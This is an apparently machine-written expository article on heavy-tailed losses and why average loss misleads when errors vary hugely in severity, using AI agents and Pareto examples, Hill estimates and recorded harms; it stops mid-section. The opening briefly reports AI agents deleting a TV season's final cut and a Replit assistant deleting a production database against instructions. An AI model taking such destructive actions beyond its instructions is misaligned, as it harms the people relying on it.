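# Heavy-tailed harms and the instability of average loss

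## Heavy-tailed losses and the average that learning minimizes

Engineers usually use average loss on a sample of cases to train and evaluate a machine-learning system. A loss, also called a harm or cost, is a number for how bad the outcome of one decision or error is, with larger numbers being worse. The average is a good summary as long as no single loss can be vastly larger than the rest. It is a poor summary when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are small but the chance of a large loss falls so slowly with its size that a few enormous ones can make up much of the total. Insurers have long had to price such losses. They also arise in machine learning when some of a system's mistakes are far worse than others.

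AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a file system or a payment account. Their mistakes vary widely in severity, but a plain count of errors weights them all equally. An agent that misfiles a document wastes a minute of somebody's time. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, described an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recall that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against its instructions.

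### Why training and evaluation use the average

Take a predictor g, which receives an input Z and should produce the answer Y. A loss function ℓ turns each attempt into a number, ℓ(g(Z), Y). The expected loss is the average of that number over the whole distribution of cases, each outcome weighted by its probability. Statisticians call it the mean, and learning theorists call it the risk. Nobody can compute it for a real task, because nobody has the whole distribution. What people have is n observed cases with losses X₁, …, Xₙ, and so they compute the sample average, or empirical risk:

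(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n

Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2014), in *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses*, describe training as choosing, from a class of candidate predictors, the one with the smallest average loss on the sample. This procedure is called empirical risk minimization.

The law of large numbers justifies substituting the sample average for the expected loss. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, a finite expected loss is enough for the sample average to approach it as the number of cases, n, grows. But the law does not give the n needed for a close approximation, which depends heavily on the distribution's tail.

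Training requires more than this, because the average has to be accurate for all the candidates at once. Suppose every candidate's sample average is within some distance D of its expected loss. The chosen candidate's expected loss is then at most D above its sample average. That sample average is no higher than the best candidate's, which is at most D above the best candidate's expected loss. So the chosen candidate's expected loss is at most 2D above the best candidate's. This bound is useful only if D is small, and Brownlees and colleagues point out that nearly all the theory showing that D is small assumes either bounded losses or tails about as thin as a bell curve's. Without such an assumption, the method can do much worse, because sample averages become poor estimates of expected losses. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (2023) describes the theory for heavy-tailed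 data as still not fully explored.

Agent evaluation also relies on an average, but a cruder one. Rabanser and colleagues observe that it centres on the mean success rate, which counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as equal failures. Measuring the success rate amounts to averaging a loss that is 0 for success and 1 for failure. This loss can't be heavy-tailed, only because it leaves out how much harm each failure does.

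*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that two actions may each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong, even though one is a read-only search that anybody can repeat and the other is an irreversible transfer. It therefore multiplies the probability of failure by its consequence to get the expected harm of each action. A simulation compared two ways of choosing which actions to check with the same computing budget. One ranked actions by the probability of error alone, and the other also weighed consequence and reversibility. The second method reduced the share of runs with a harmful side effect from 14.75 to 7.02 percent, but task success also fell by 1.79 points, because the success rate weights every error equally. The simulation assumes how well each kind of check works, so the size of the reduction in harm is weak evidence about real agents. Still, anyone who looked only at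 the success rate would have picked the more harmful policy.

So the loss has to include severity, and the scale used to measure severity matters. Rabanser and colleagues grade violations as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, which makes the worst violation four times as bad as the mildest. Zhang and colleagues clip consequences to between 0 and 1. These scores are workable for comparing systems, but losses measured in money or lives have no such ceiling, and one error can easily be a million times as harmful as another.

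### What makes a tail heavy

The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > x) that a loss X exceeds x, for large x. Definitions of "heavy-tailed" vary between fields, as Nair, Wierman and Zwart warn in their textbook *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive rate μ, the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−μx) is unbounded as x grows. This means that the tail falls more slowly than any exponential. The normal and exponential distributions are both light-tailed.

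Moments give a finer measure of how heavy a tail is. The k-th moment of a loss is the expected value of its k-th power, so the first moment is the mean. The variance is the expected squared distance from the mean, which equals the second moment minus the square of the mean. Its square root σ is the standard deviation. When the tail is heavy enough, the sum or integral that defines a moment grows without limit, so the moment is infinite. Some heavy-tailed distributions still have finite moments of every order, such as the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve.

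The heavy tails that cause the most trouble fall roughly like a power of x:

P(X > x) ≈ x^(−α)

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, losses above 1,000 are a hundred times rarer than losses above 100; with α = 1, they are only ten times rarer. Some authors instead quote the exponent of the density, which is α + 1.

In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman illustrates the difference with fifty students whose heights add up to about 300 feet and whose Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000. Both totals are high, probably because many students are a little over six feet tall and one student is a celebrity with about a million followers. Losses that follow the common heavy-tailed distributions behave like the follower counts. When t is very large, the probability that a sum of n losses exceeds t is close to n times the probability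 that a single loss does, so an extreme total almost always comes from one extreme loss.

### Two running examples

A hypothetical company lets an AI agent handle its files, e-mail and payments. Before trusting the agent further, the company asks human experts to review a random sample of n of the agent's actions and record what each error would cost if nobody caught it. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every action contains a flaw and that the cheapest flaw costs 1 dollar to fix.

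In the two-valued example the loss is 1 in almost every case, and 1,000,000 with probability p = 1 in 10,000. Perhaps the agent now and then wipes the customer database. The expected loss is

0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100.9999,

or about 101. Nearly all of it comes from an event that 9,999 actions out of 10,000 do not contain. The second moment is 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000,000², which is about 100,000,001. Subtracting the square of the mean, about 10,201, leaves a variance of about 99,990,000 and a standard deviation of about 10,000, a hundred times the mean.

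In the Pareto example the loss is at least 1, and P(X > x) = x^(−α) for every x ≥ 1. Losses range continuously from trivial to ruinous, with no separate catastrophe. The density is αx^(−α−1), so the mean is the integral of αx^(−α) from 1 to infinity, which equals α/(α − 1) if α > 1 and is infinite otherwise. The integral for the second moment has one more power of x, so it equals α/(α − 2) if α > 2 and is infinite otherwise. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, state the general rule that the n-th moment of a Pareto loss is infinite exactly when α ≤ n.

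This gives three regimes. One value of α from each shows how they differ:

| | α = 3 | α = 1.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime | finite variance (α above 2) | finite mean, infinite variance (α above 1, up to 2) | infinite mean (α of 1 or less) |
| Median loss | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.38 |
| Expected loss | 1.5 | 3 | infinite |
| Variance | 0.75 | infinite | infinite |
| Chance of a loss above 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 32,000 | about 1 in 250 |
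| Share of expected loss from the costliest 1 percent | about 5 percent | about 22 percent | not defined |

The median row shows that half of the agent's errors cost less than 2.40 dollars in all three columns, so a reviewer who looked at a dozen typical errors would struggle to tell the regimes apart.

In the middle regime the expected loss is finite, but most observations lie well below it. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses the example of the power law behind the "80/20 rule", under which a fifth of the cases account for four fifths of the total, and puts the share of observations below the true mean at 92 percent. For the exact Pareto law with that property, α is about 1.16, the mean is about 7.2 times the minimum, and about 90 percent of observations fall below the mean.

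Even when a loss distribution has an infinite mean, the average of any finite set of recorded losses is finite. Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that if researchers repeat the same finite study many times, the average will usually be modest but occasionally gigantic, and the averages won't settle around any value. The average from one study is therefore a poor guide to what the next study will find.

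Chen and Wang address the objection that real losses have a ceiling, and therefore a finite mean, because the world contains a finite amount of money. They answer that infinite-mean models nevertheless fit many records better, including losses from cyber incidents and nuclear accidents, and that imposing a ceiling can give varying or misleading results. The Pareto example with α = 0.8 supports their point about ceilings. The expected loss is about 75 if every loss is capped at a million, and about 311 if the cap is a billion. The mean is now finite, but it depends mostly on the analyst's choice of cap, and a sample whose largest loss is a few thousand does not help the analyst choose.

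### How the average misleads

A few draws may dominate the sample average, so that it varies widely from one sample to the next. Or the catastrophe may be absent from the sample, making the average far too low.

The two-valued example shows both. Suppose the experts review 1,000 actions. The true average loss is about 101, but no review of this size can produce an average near it. About nine times in ten, the experts will find no catastrophe, and the average will be exactly 1, about a hundredth of the true figure. If they find one, the average will be about 1,001, roughly ten times too high, and that single record will account for 99.9 percent of it.

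The two-valued example is not heavy-tailed, because its losses never exceed a million. Its variance is therefore finite, but the average loss is still unstable because the failure is both rare and severe, which makes the standard deviation a hundred times the mean. People often confuse this condition with a heavy tail because both involve rare disasters. A heavy tail means that however large the worst loss so far, a much larger one remains fairly likely by comparison.

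The difference affects what the experts can learn from their records. Under the Pareto law, a loss above x has a 10^(−α) chance of exceeding 10x, whatever x is. Ordinary losses therefore carry some information about extreme ones, provided the law holds that far out. In the two-valued example they carry none, because a thousand entries of 1 dollar look the same whether the rare error costs a million dollars, costs a billion or does not exist.

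## How the sample average behaves as the tail grows heavier

In the two-valued example, a review of 1,000 actions misses the catastrophe with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.90, and the sample average is then 1 instead of 101. A large enough review would correct this, because the expected loss is finite and the law of large numbers applies. For Pareto losses, the number of cases needed grows without bound as α falls towards 1, and when α is 1 or less, no number is enough because the expected loss is infinite.

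### Finite variance

Suppose the company wants a 95 percent chance that its review contains the catastrophe at least once. The chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, so n has to satisfy (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With p = 1 in 10,000, the company has to review about 30,000 actions.

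People more often use the rule in reverse. If an event has not occurred in n cases, its probability is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 actions without a catastrophe, the probability of one could still be as high as 0.003 per action. If the company knows that a catastrophe would cost a million dollars, its record is compatible with an expected loss between 1 and about 3,000 dollars per action. If it doesn't know the cost, the rule gives no upper limit on the expected loss.

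Even when a review includes a catastrophe, its average can still be very inaccurate. A review of 30,000 actions contains three catastrophes on average, and each adds about 33 to the sample average. The company would calculate an average of about 34 if it found one catastrophe, 68 if it found two and 134 if it found four. It would find exactly three, which gives the right average, only 22 percent of the time. The review has to cover about a million actions, including about a hundred catastrophes, before the standard deviation of the average falls to a tenth of the true mean.

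A general bound lies behind this arithmetic. The average of n independent losses has variance σ²/n. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the probability that the average is off by t or more to at most σ²/(nt²). Setting that limit equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below

σ/√(nδ).

Chebyshev's bound is a weak guarantee when the company wants to be nearly certain, because δ is under the root in the denominator. On bell-curve data the error is only of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n), which statisticians call a sub-Gaussian error. In units of σ/√n, the bell-curve error is 2.0 at δ = 0.05, compared with 4.5 from Chebyshev's bound. At δ = one in a million, the two figures are 4.9 and 1,000.

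Chebyshev's bound uses nothing about the distribution except its variance, but Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proved that for the sample average it is nearly exact in the worst case. For any n and t, take a loss that equals its mean almost always, but lies above or below it by nt with probability σ²/(2n²t²) each way. Its variance is n²t² × σ²/(n²t²) = σ². If exactly one of the n draws deviates, the average moves by exactly t. The probability of this is n × σ²/(n²t²) = σ²/(nt²), which is Chebyshev's bound, times a factor close to 1. At δ = 0.01, the error in Catoni's worst case is within 1.5 percent of σ/√(nδ).

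The two-valued example is nearly as bad as this contrived-looking distribution. A review of 1,000 actions has a 0.095 probability of including at least one catastrophe, which would put the average loss at least 900 above the true mean. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of an error that large to at most 0.123.

The worst case depends on n, because the rare value has to be n times the error. If the distribution is fixed and has finite variance, the errors come to resemble a bell curve as n grows, by the central limit theorem. Catoni notes that the weakness of the average disappears in this limit, and suggests that this may be why it went unnoticed for so long. He also shows that when the kurtosis is bounded, the average behaves roughly as it does on bell-curve data up to a confidence of about 1 − 1/n, and worse beyond that. (The kurtosis is the expected fourth power of the distance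 from the mean, divided by the squared variance. For the two-valued example it is about 10,000.)

Model selection requires confidence this high because the average has to be accurate for all the candidates at once, so each one gets only a fraction of the permitted probability of failure. With 1,000 candidates and an overall δ of 0.05, each average is allowed a δ of 0.00005. The bell-curve error is then about 4σ/√n, and Chebyshev's is about 141σ/√n. Catoni gives the example of choosing 10 parameters out of 100, which produces about 17 trillion candidates. Other estimators of the mean, such as median-of-means and Catoni's, come close to the sub-Gaussian error while assuming only a finite variance.

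### Infinite variance

For Pareto losses with α of 2 or less, σ is infinite, so Chebyshev's inequality gives no useful bound. The sample average still converges to the expected loss if α is above 1. How fast it converges depends on the largest loss in the sample, because a large total is usually due to a single draw.

To see why, take α = 1.5 and a review of 1,000 actions, for which the expected total loss is 3,000. The total could overshoot by 10,000 because one action causes a loss of 10,000. Each action has a chance of 10,000^(−1.5), or one in a million, of causing a loss that large, so the chance that any of them does is about 1 in 1,000. Alternatively, two actions could cause losses of 5,000 each. There are about 500,000 pairs of actions, and the chance for each pair is 5,000^(−3), or 8 in a trillion, so the chance that any pair does this is about 4 in a million. The single large loss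 is therefore about 250 times as likely as the pair.

With an exponential tail, large totals come instead from many losses that are each somewhat above average. If P(X > x) = e^(−x), one loss above x is as improbable as two losses above x/2, and there are far more pairs of actions than single actions. With a power law, the approximation that only one loss matters becomes exact in the limit, but slowly. For power-law losses in whole numbers, *Quantitative bounds for large deviations of heavy tailed random variables* (2022) gives a bound on the approximation's relative error that shrinks only about as fast as n^(−1/5) when α is 1.5.

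The largest loss also determines the typical error of the average. Among n Pareto losses, the expected number above m is n × m^(−α). This equals 1 when m = n^(1/α), so the largest loss is typically of about that size. Its contribution to the average is

n^(1/α) / n = n^(−(α−1)/α).

The smaller losses add an error of the same order. Losses up to m have a second moment of about α/(2 − α) × m^(2−α), so the standard deviation of their sum is of order √(n × m^(2−α)). Setting m = n^(1/α) makes this n^(1/α), which is also the order of the largest loss. The error of the average therefore shrinks like n^(−(α−1)/α), and halving it takes 2^(α/(α−1)) times as much data.

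| Tail | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| finite variance | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| α = 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| α = 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| α = 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times | 100 billion times |

The argument above gives only orders of magnitude, but *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) proves a guarantee for every sample size. It assumes that some moment of order 1 + ε is finite, with ε between 0 and 1, and bounds the error by a constant times (1/(δn^ε))^(1/(1+ε)). For a Pareto loss, 1 + ε can be any value below α, so the rate can be arbitrarily close to the one in the table. Much like the argument above, the proof separates the case where some draw lies more than n times the tolerated error from the mean from the case where none does, which it handles with a version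 of Chebyshev's argument. A two-valued distribution much like Catoni's shows that the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

Under that guarantee, the error grows roughly like δ^(−1/α) as the allowed chance of failure, δ, shrinks. At α = 1.5, reducing δ from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the error by about 22. Over the same range, Chebyshev's bound for finite variance grows tenfold, and the bell-curve error only doubles.

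More data does not make the errors bell-shaped either. *On the asymptotic distribution of the mean absolute deviation about the mean* (2014) restates a classical result that it credits to Gnedenko and Kolmogorov: for Pareto losses with α between 1 and 2, the error multiplied by n^((α−1)/α) converges to a stable distribution, one of the family of possible limits for sums of independent draws. The bell curve is the member with α = 2, and the others have power-law tails, with the same α as the losses. However large the sample, the average is occasionally off by many times its typical error, and these very large errors are overestimates when losses have a lower limit but no upper one.

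*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the number of draws from a one-sided stable law needed to match the accuracy of 30 draws from a bell curve: 737 at α = 1.5, about 1.9 million at α = 1.25 and about 186 trillion at α = 1.125. These counts depend on how one matches the scales of two unlike distributions, so the exact figures matter less than how fast they rise as α falls.

The Pareto example with α = 1.1 shows what this means for one sample. The expected loss is 1.1/0.1 = 11, and the share of losses below it is 1 − 11^(−1.1), or about 93 percent. In a review of 10,000 actions the largest loss is typically about 10,000^(1/1.1), or 4,330. The part of the expected loss that comes from losses above m is the integral of αx^(−α) from m to infinity, α/(α − 1) × m^(1−α). Dividing by the mean, α/(α − 1), leaves the share m^(1−α). With m = n^(1/α) that share is

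n^(−(α−1)/α) = 10,000^(−1/11) ≈ 0.43.

So 43 percent of the expected loss lies beyond the typical largest of 10,000 observations. This share follows the same formula as the error rate, so it also falls to a tenth only at n = 100 billion. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* calls the part of the expected loss above the sample's largest loss hidden and the part below it visible. If the largest loss is allowed to vary between samples instead of being fixed at 4,330, the hidden share averages about 41 percent. At α = 3, it is only about 0.2 percent after 10,000 draws. The probability of a loss beyond the sample's largest is about 1/n whatever the tail, so a list of frequencies looks equally complete for light and heavy tails.

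The company cannot detect this from the sample. In about 37 percent of reviews, no loss exceeds 4,330. The average is then around 6.2, and the usual formula for its standard error gives half a dollar or less. An analyst using that formula would report a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 7, although the true value is 11. A single loss of about 48,000 would lift the average to 11, but only about 7 percent of reviews contain one that large.

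### Infinite mean

When α is below 1, the typical largest loss, n^(1/α), is larger than n, so its contribution to the average, n^(1/α−1), grows with the sample. At α = 0.8 the average grows roughly like the fourth root of n, so a company that reviews 10,000 times as many actions should expect an average about ten times as high. Someone comparing the two reviews could easily conclude that the agent had got worse, when only the sample size had changed. Chen and Wang point out that the average of independent losses with an infinite mean tends to infinity with probability 1, and warn that practitioners can overlook this.

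*Error Rates for Large Deviations* (2025) describes how the limit theorem changes at α = 1. For α between 1 and 2, one subtracts the expected total from the sum and rescales the remainder. For α below 1, no subtraction is needed because the sum is of order n^(1/α). At exactly α = 1, one subtracts n times the mean of the losses up to a cut-off that rises with n. For the Pareto law that mean is about ln n, so the average grows like the logarithm of the sample size.

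The largest loss also remains a substantial share of the total, however large the sample. If the largest of n losses is m, the others add up to about n × α/(1 − α) × m^(1−α). Since n × m^(−α) averages 1, the total is on average about 1/(1 − α) times the largest loss. For α = 0.8, the total averages about five times the largest loss, whether the sample contains a thousand losses or a billion.

Averaging normally makes an outcome more predictable, and insurance relies on this. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that averaging makes matters worse for Pareto losses with infinite mean (α of 1 or less). If two or more independent losses have the same α, their average, with any positive weights that add up to 1, is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level above the minimum loss. Probability theorists call this first-order stochastic dominance.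 Anyone who prefers smaller losses to larger ones, and whose way of valuing risks gives finite answers here, should choose the single loss.

For two equally weighted losses Y₁ and Y₂ with α = 1, the average is more likely than a single loss to exceed any level x above 1. A single loss exceeds x with probability 1/x. Let d = 2x − 1. If Y₂ is at least d, which has probability 1/d, the average is at least x because Y₁ is at least 1. If Y₂ is below d, the average still reaches x when Y₁ is at least d, which adds (1 − 1/d) × 1/d. Together these cases have probability (2d − 1)/d², which is greater than 2/(d + 1) = 1/x for every d above 1. This total leaves out the cases in which both losses are below d but their average still reaches x. At x = 5, a single loss exceeds the level with probability 0.20, the two cases counted here give 0.21, and the exact figure for the average is 0.24.

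For very large x, a rougher calculation shows how the effect of averaging depends on α. The average of n losses exceeds x if their total exceeds nx, which usually happens because a single loss exceeds nx. The probability is therefore about n × (nx)^(−α), which equals n^(1−α) times the probability that a single loss exceeds x. With 100 losses, averaging makes an extreme result ten times rarer if α = 1.5, but about 2.5 times more common if α = 0.8.

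No such theorem can hold for losses with a finite mean. The expected value of a positive loss is the area under its curve of exceedance probabilities. If the average had a higher curve than the single loss, it would also have a higher mean, but the two means are equal. This contradiction disappears when both means are infinite. In *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, Vincent (2026) connects the two cases by showing that spreading a risk always raises the probability of exceeding small thresholds, and that for certain infinite-mean losses the increase extends to all thresholds. Vincent also traces earlier special cases, including one from 2002 for two Pareto losses with α = 0.5, and extends the result to equally weighted averages of a Pareto law restricted to whole numbers. The result fails for some unequal weights under that law, so the theorem does not cover every infinite-mean loss.

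If ten companies whose agents cause independent losses with α = 0.8 agree to pool those losses equally, each pays a tenth of its own losses and a tenth of everyone else's. Chen and colleagues describe two competing effects, since each company's individual payments become smaller but more frequent. For infinite-mean Pareto losses, the higher frequency outweighs the smaller size at every level, so joining the pool makes a company's reserve more likely to run out, however large it is. The result also covers losses that are zero unless a rare event triggers them, which is how insurers usually model catastrophes.

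In *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) modelled trading of losses between such companies. In equilibrium, the companies may swap whole positions but never share them. A transfer to an outside party with a greater tolerance for risk can still benefit both sides. Similar transfers occur in practice with marine liability claims, for which Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, show estimates of 1/α between 0.8 and 1.1. They conclude that it is questionable whether a mean exists and that simple insurance is impossible, and note that reinsurers typically take over such tail risk for a negotiated premium.

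The theorem also applies to the company's review, because the sample average is an equally weighted pool of observations. Chen and Wang report a generalization in which spreading the weights more evenly always makes the weighted average stochastically larger. So an average of 2,000 independent infinite-mean Pareto losses is more likely than an average of 1,000 to exceed any given level above the minimum.

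The independence assumption limits where the theorem applies, although the results also cover certain kinds of negative dependence and a few special forms of positive dependence. Agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistake and cause large losses at the same time, and the theorem does not establish in general how a pool of such losses would compare with a single one.

### The objection that every real harm is finite

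The theory in the last few pages matters for real losses, even though every real loss has a ceiling and therefore a finite mean and variance. The mean can depend mostly on where the ceiling lies, as it did for the capped Pareto losses with α = 0.8, and a heavier tail makes this dependence stronger.

Suppose losses follow the Pareto law with α = 0.7 up to a cap c, and every larger loss counts as c. The mean is the area under the exceedance curve from 0 to c, which is 1 plus the integral of x^(−α) from 1 to c:

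(c^(1−α) − α) / (1 − α).

The expected loss is 208 with a cap of a million and 1,668 with a cap of a billion. A loss above a million has a probability of about 1 in 16,000, so slightly more than half of all reviews of 10,000 actions contain none. These reviews look the same under either cap, although the expected loss is eight times as large under the higher one.

The finite variance helps just as little until the sample is very large. Reducing the standard deviation of the average to a tenth of the mean takes about 220,000 actions with the cap at a million and about 28 million with the cap at a billion. At much smaller sample sizes, the average drifts upwards with n as it would if the mean were infinite.

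Capping each loss also removes only part of the disadvantage of pooling. Chen and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds for levels up to the smallest product of a cap and its weight in the pool. If ten companies share losses equally and each loss is capped at a billion, a company's share of the pooled losses is still more likely than its own loss to exceed any level up to 100 million.

Chen and Wang base their case for infinite-mean models on observations like these. They cite Mandelbrot's argument that finite sample moments don't prove the true moments are finite, because the sample moments may keep growing as the sample does. Infinite means also arise in simple ways. If U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then 1/U exceeds x with probability 1/x, which is the Pareto law with α = 1. They advise that when an analyst cannot rule out an infinite mean, methods based on the ranking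 of observations are safer than methods based on moments. The 2024 paper on risk exchange concedes that nobody can be sure that an infinite-mean model generated any real data set.

Albrecher and Beirlant object that a pure power law assigns probability to losses that are unreasonably large or impossible. Insurance policies have contractual limits, and a flood can destroy only the buildings it reaches. Insurers also inspect the largest claims more closely, which can make the far tail lighter than the moderately large claims suggest. Statisticians model this lighter tail by tempering, which means multiplying the power law by a factor such as e^(−βx), so that it holds over a middle range and then declines faster.

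Albrecher and Beirlant use yearly flood losses in Germany from 1980 to 2013, measured as a percentage of the value of all buildings. On a plot where a power law appears as a straight line, the points follow a line at first but bend away from it over the 15 years with the largest losses. A power law with an upper limit fits the bend, and they estimate the limit at 0.28 percent of the value of all buildings. Extending the straight part would predict far worse floods than the largest years support. The estimate of the limit is uncertain because there are only 34 yearly totals, and a loss above it would not be astonishing. Still, the bend is evidence about the tail, and a power law without an upper limit does not account for it.

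These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the German record comes close enough to its upper limit for the limit to be visible in the data, whereas Chen and Wang are concerned with limits orders of magnitude beyond anything in the data. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) treats losses of the second kind, which have an upper limit but appear to have an infinite mean.

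For the company with the AI agent, the answer may differ between kinds of error. If the payment account has a hard limit of 10,000 dollars and nothing else is at stake, the loss has a ceiling of 10,000 dollars. With α = 0.7, the expected loss is then about 50 dollars. Reviewing about 9,500 actions reduces the standard deviation of the average to a tenth of the expected loss, and about 15 of those actions will have hit the limit. If the agent can also leak the customer database, the company knows only that the damage is finite, and after a review of the same size, the estimate of expected loss still depends almost entirely on the ceiling the analyst assumes.

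## How heavy the tails of recorded harms are

The average of 10,000 losses is a good estimate of the mean if α is 3 and a poor one if α is 1.1, so anyone who relies on an average needs at least a rough idea of α. Researchers have estimated α for nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, wars and other kinds of harm. Many of the estimates are below 1, but they depend heavily on how the losses were recorded and which ones the analyst counts as extreme. Public records of AI incidents mostly contain grades of severity instead of measurements, and grades alone do not determine α.

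### The Hill estimator

The usual method estimates α from the logarithms of losses. If P(X > x) = x^(−α), then P(ln X > t) = e^(−αt), so the logarithm of a Pareto loss follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The same is true above any threshold u if we replace each loss by its ratio to u. The average logarithm of these ratios therefore estimates 1/α, and its reciprocal estimates α.

To compute the Hill estimator, as Chen and Wang describe it, take the r largest losses and call them L₁, …, Lᵣ, from largest to smallest. Divide each by the smallest, average the logarithms of the ratios, and invert:

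α̂ = r / (ln(L₁/Lᵣ) + ln(L₂/Lᵣ) + … + ln(Lᵣ/Lᵣ))

Suppose the five largest losses in a review are 20,000, 5,000, 2,000, 1,500 and 1,000 dollars. Their ratios to the smallest are 20, 5, 2, 1.5 and 1, with logarithms of 3.00, 1.61, 0.69, 0.41 and 0. The average logarithm is 1.14, and the estimate of α is its reciprocal, 0.88. Because the last logarithm is always zero, some versions divide the sum of the logarithms by r − 1 (here 4) instead of r, which gives an estimate of 0.70. The difference only matters when r is small.

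An exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of r logarithms has a relative error of about 1/√r. The estimate of α is the inverse of that average and has roughly the same relative error, so its standard error is about α/√r. An estimate of 0.85 from 50 losses has a standard error of 0.12 and a 95 percent interval of about 0.61 to 1.09. Because the interval includes 1, 50 losses are too few to determine whether the mean exists. Excluding 1 with an estimate of 0.85 would take about 124 large losses, or a record of roughly 2,500 losses if the analyst treats the top 5 percent as large.

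The analyst also has to choose r. A small r makes the estimate noisy, and a large r brings in ordinary losses that may not follow the power law. Chen and Wang suggest using between 1 and 5 percent of the sample. Analysts usually plot the estimate against r and look for a stretch where it stays nearly constant. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, Canada, the estimate levels off at about 0.85. Some data sets have no such stretch. Dependence between successive losses can also distort the estimate.

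### Estimates for recorded harms

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiles 174 accidents at nuclear facilities and expresses the damage in 2013 dollars, counting each death as 6 million dollars. For the 59 accidents after 1980 that cost more than 20 million dollars, it estimates α at about 0.55. The estimate stays between 0.5 and 0.6 as the threshold rises from 20 million to 1 billion dollars. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for about 60 percent of the damage from all 174 accidents. According to *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), a share that large corresponds to an α of 0.4 under a pure Pareto law, but this figure depends on one event.

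*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) examines 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the 331 conflicts above 25,000 deaths gives an α of about 0.67. (The true mean is still finite, because a war's death toll cannot exceed the world's population.) The death tolls are very uncertain; estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, range from 8 to 36 million. But α barely changed when Cirillo and Taleb drew each toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates, because doubling a loss adds only 0.69 to its logarithm. A harder problem is that historians combine decades of fighting, such as the Mongol invasions, into single events with enormous death tolls.

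Estimates of the tail index for cyber losses vary widely. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, started with about 132,000 events from a commercial database, mostly affecting organisations in the United States, but only 3,792 had both a monetary loss and the company details they needed. Their Hill estimates were below 1, and mostly below 0.5, across attack types and industries. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analyses 60,985 complaints to the French gendarmerie, most of them probably from individuals, and obtains estimates above 1.

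Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find insurance claims with a common cause. They identified more than 150 events between 2020 and 2024 that each hit at least two organisations. They measured an event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. Events ten times as large were five to seven times rarer, which implies an α between 0.70 and 0.85. But if ten times as many victims meant only five times the cost, an α of 0.77 for victims would become 1.1 for money.

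The table adds several results from Chen and Wang's survey. The interval for nuclear accidents comes from the standard error formula above, and the interval for wars comes from the standard error that Cirillo and Taleb report.

| Harm | Source | Data | Estimate of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents after 1980 | Wheatley and colleagues | 59 above 20 million dollars | 0.55 (0.41 to 0.69) |
| War deaths | Cirillo and Taleb | 331 conflicts above 25,000 deaths | 0.67 (0.57 to 0.80) |
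| Company cyber losses | Malavasi and colleagues | 3,792 losses | mostly below 0.5 |
| Cyber events, by number of victims | Henderson and colleagues | more than 150 events | 0.70 to 0.85 |
| French cybercrime complaints | *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* | 60,985 losses | 1.02 to 1.61, depending on method |
| Bank operational losses | Chen and Wang | eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2; six below 1, two of them significantly |
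| Wildfire costs in Alberta | Chen and Wang | about the top 5 percent of costs | 0.85 |
| Earthquake losses | Chen and Wang | derived from seismic theory | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Pandemic deaths | Chen and Wang | sample size not given in the survey | below 1 |

Chen and Wang chose their examples to show that infinite-mean models are useful, so the examples are not a representative sample of harms. They note that returns on financial assets typically have a finite mean. Sources also disagree about the same kind of harm. Chen and Wang cite an α of around 0.7 for some wind catastrophes, while the French study gives a range of 1.2 to 2 for windstorms and floods in insurers' classifications.

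### Why the estimates disagree

The French complaints include enough losses to make sampling error a minor problem, but the estimates still differ. Above a threshold of about 10,000 euros, the Hill estimator gives 1.04, maximum likelihood gives 1.02 and the study's own algorithm gives 1.24. Raising the threshold to about 160,000 euros gives 1.61. About 140 losses exceed that level, so the 95 percent interval is roughly 1.3 to 1.9. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise from 1.04.

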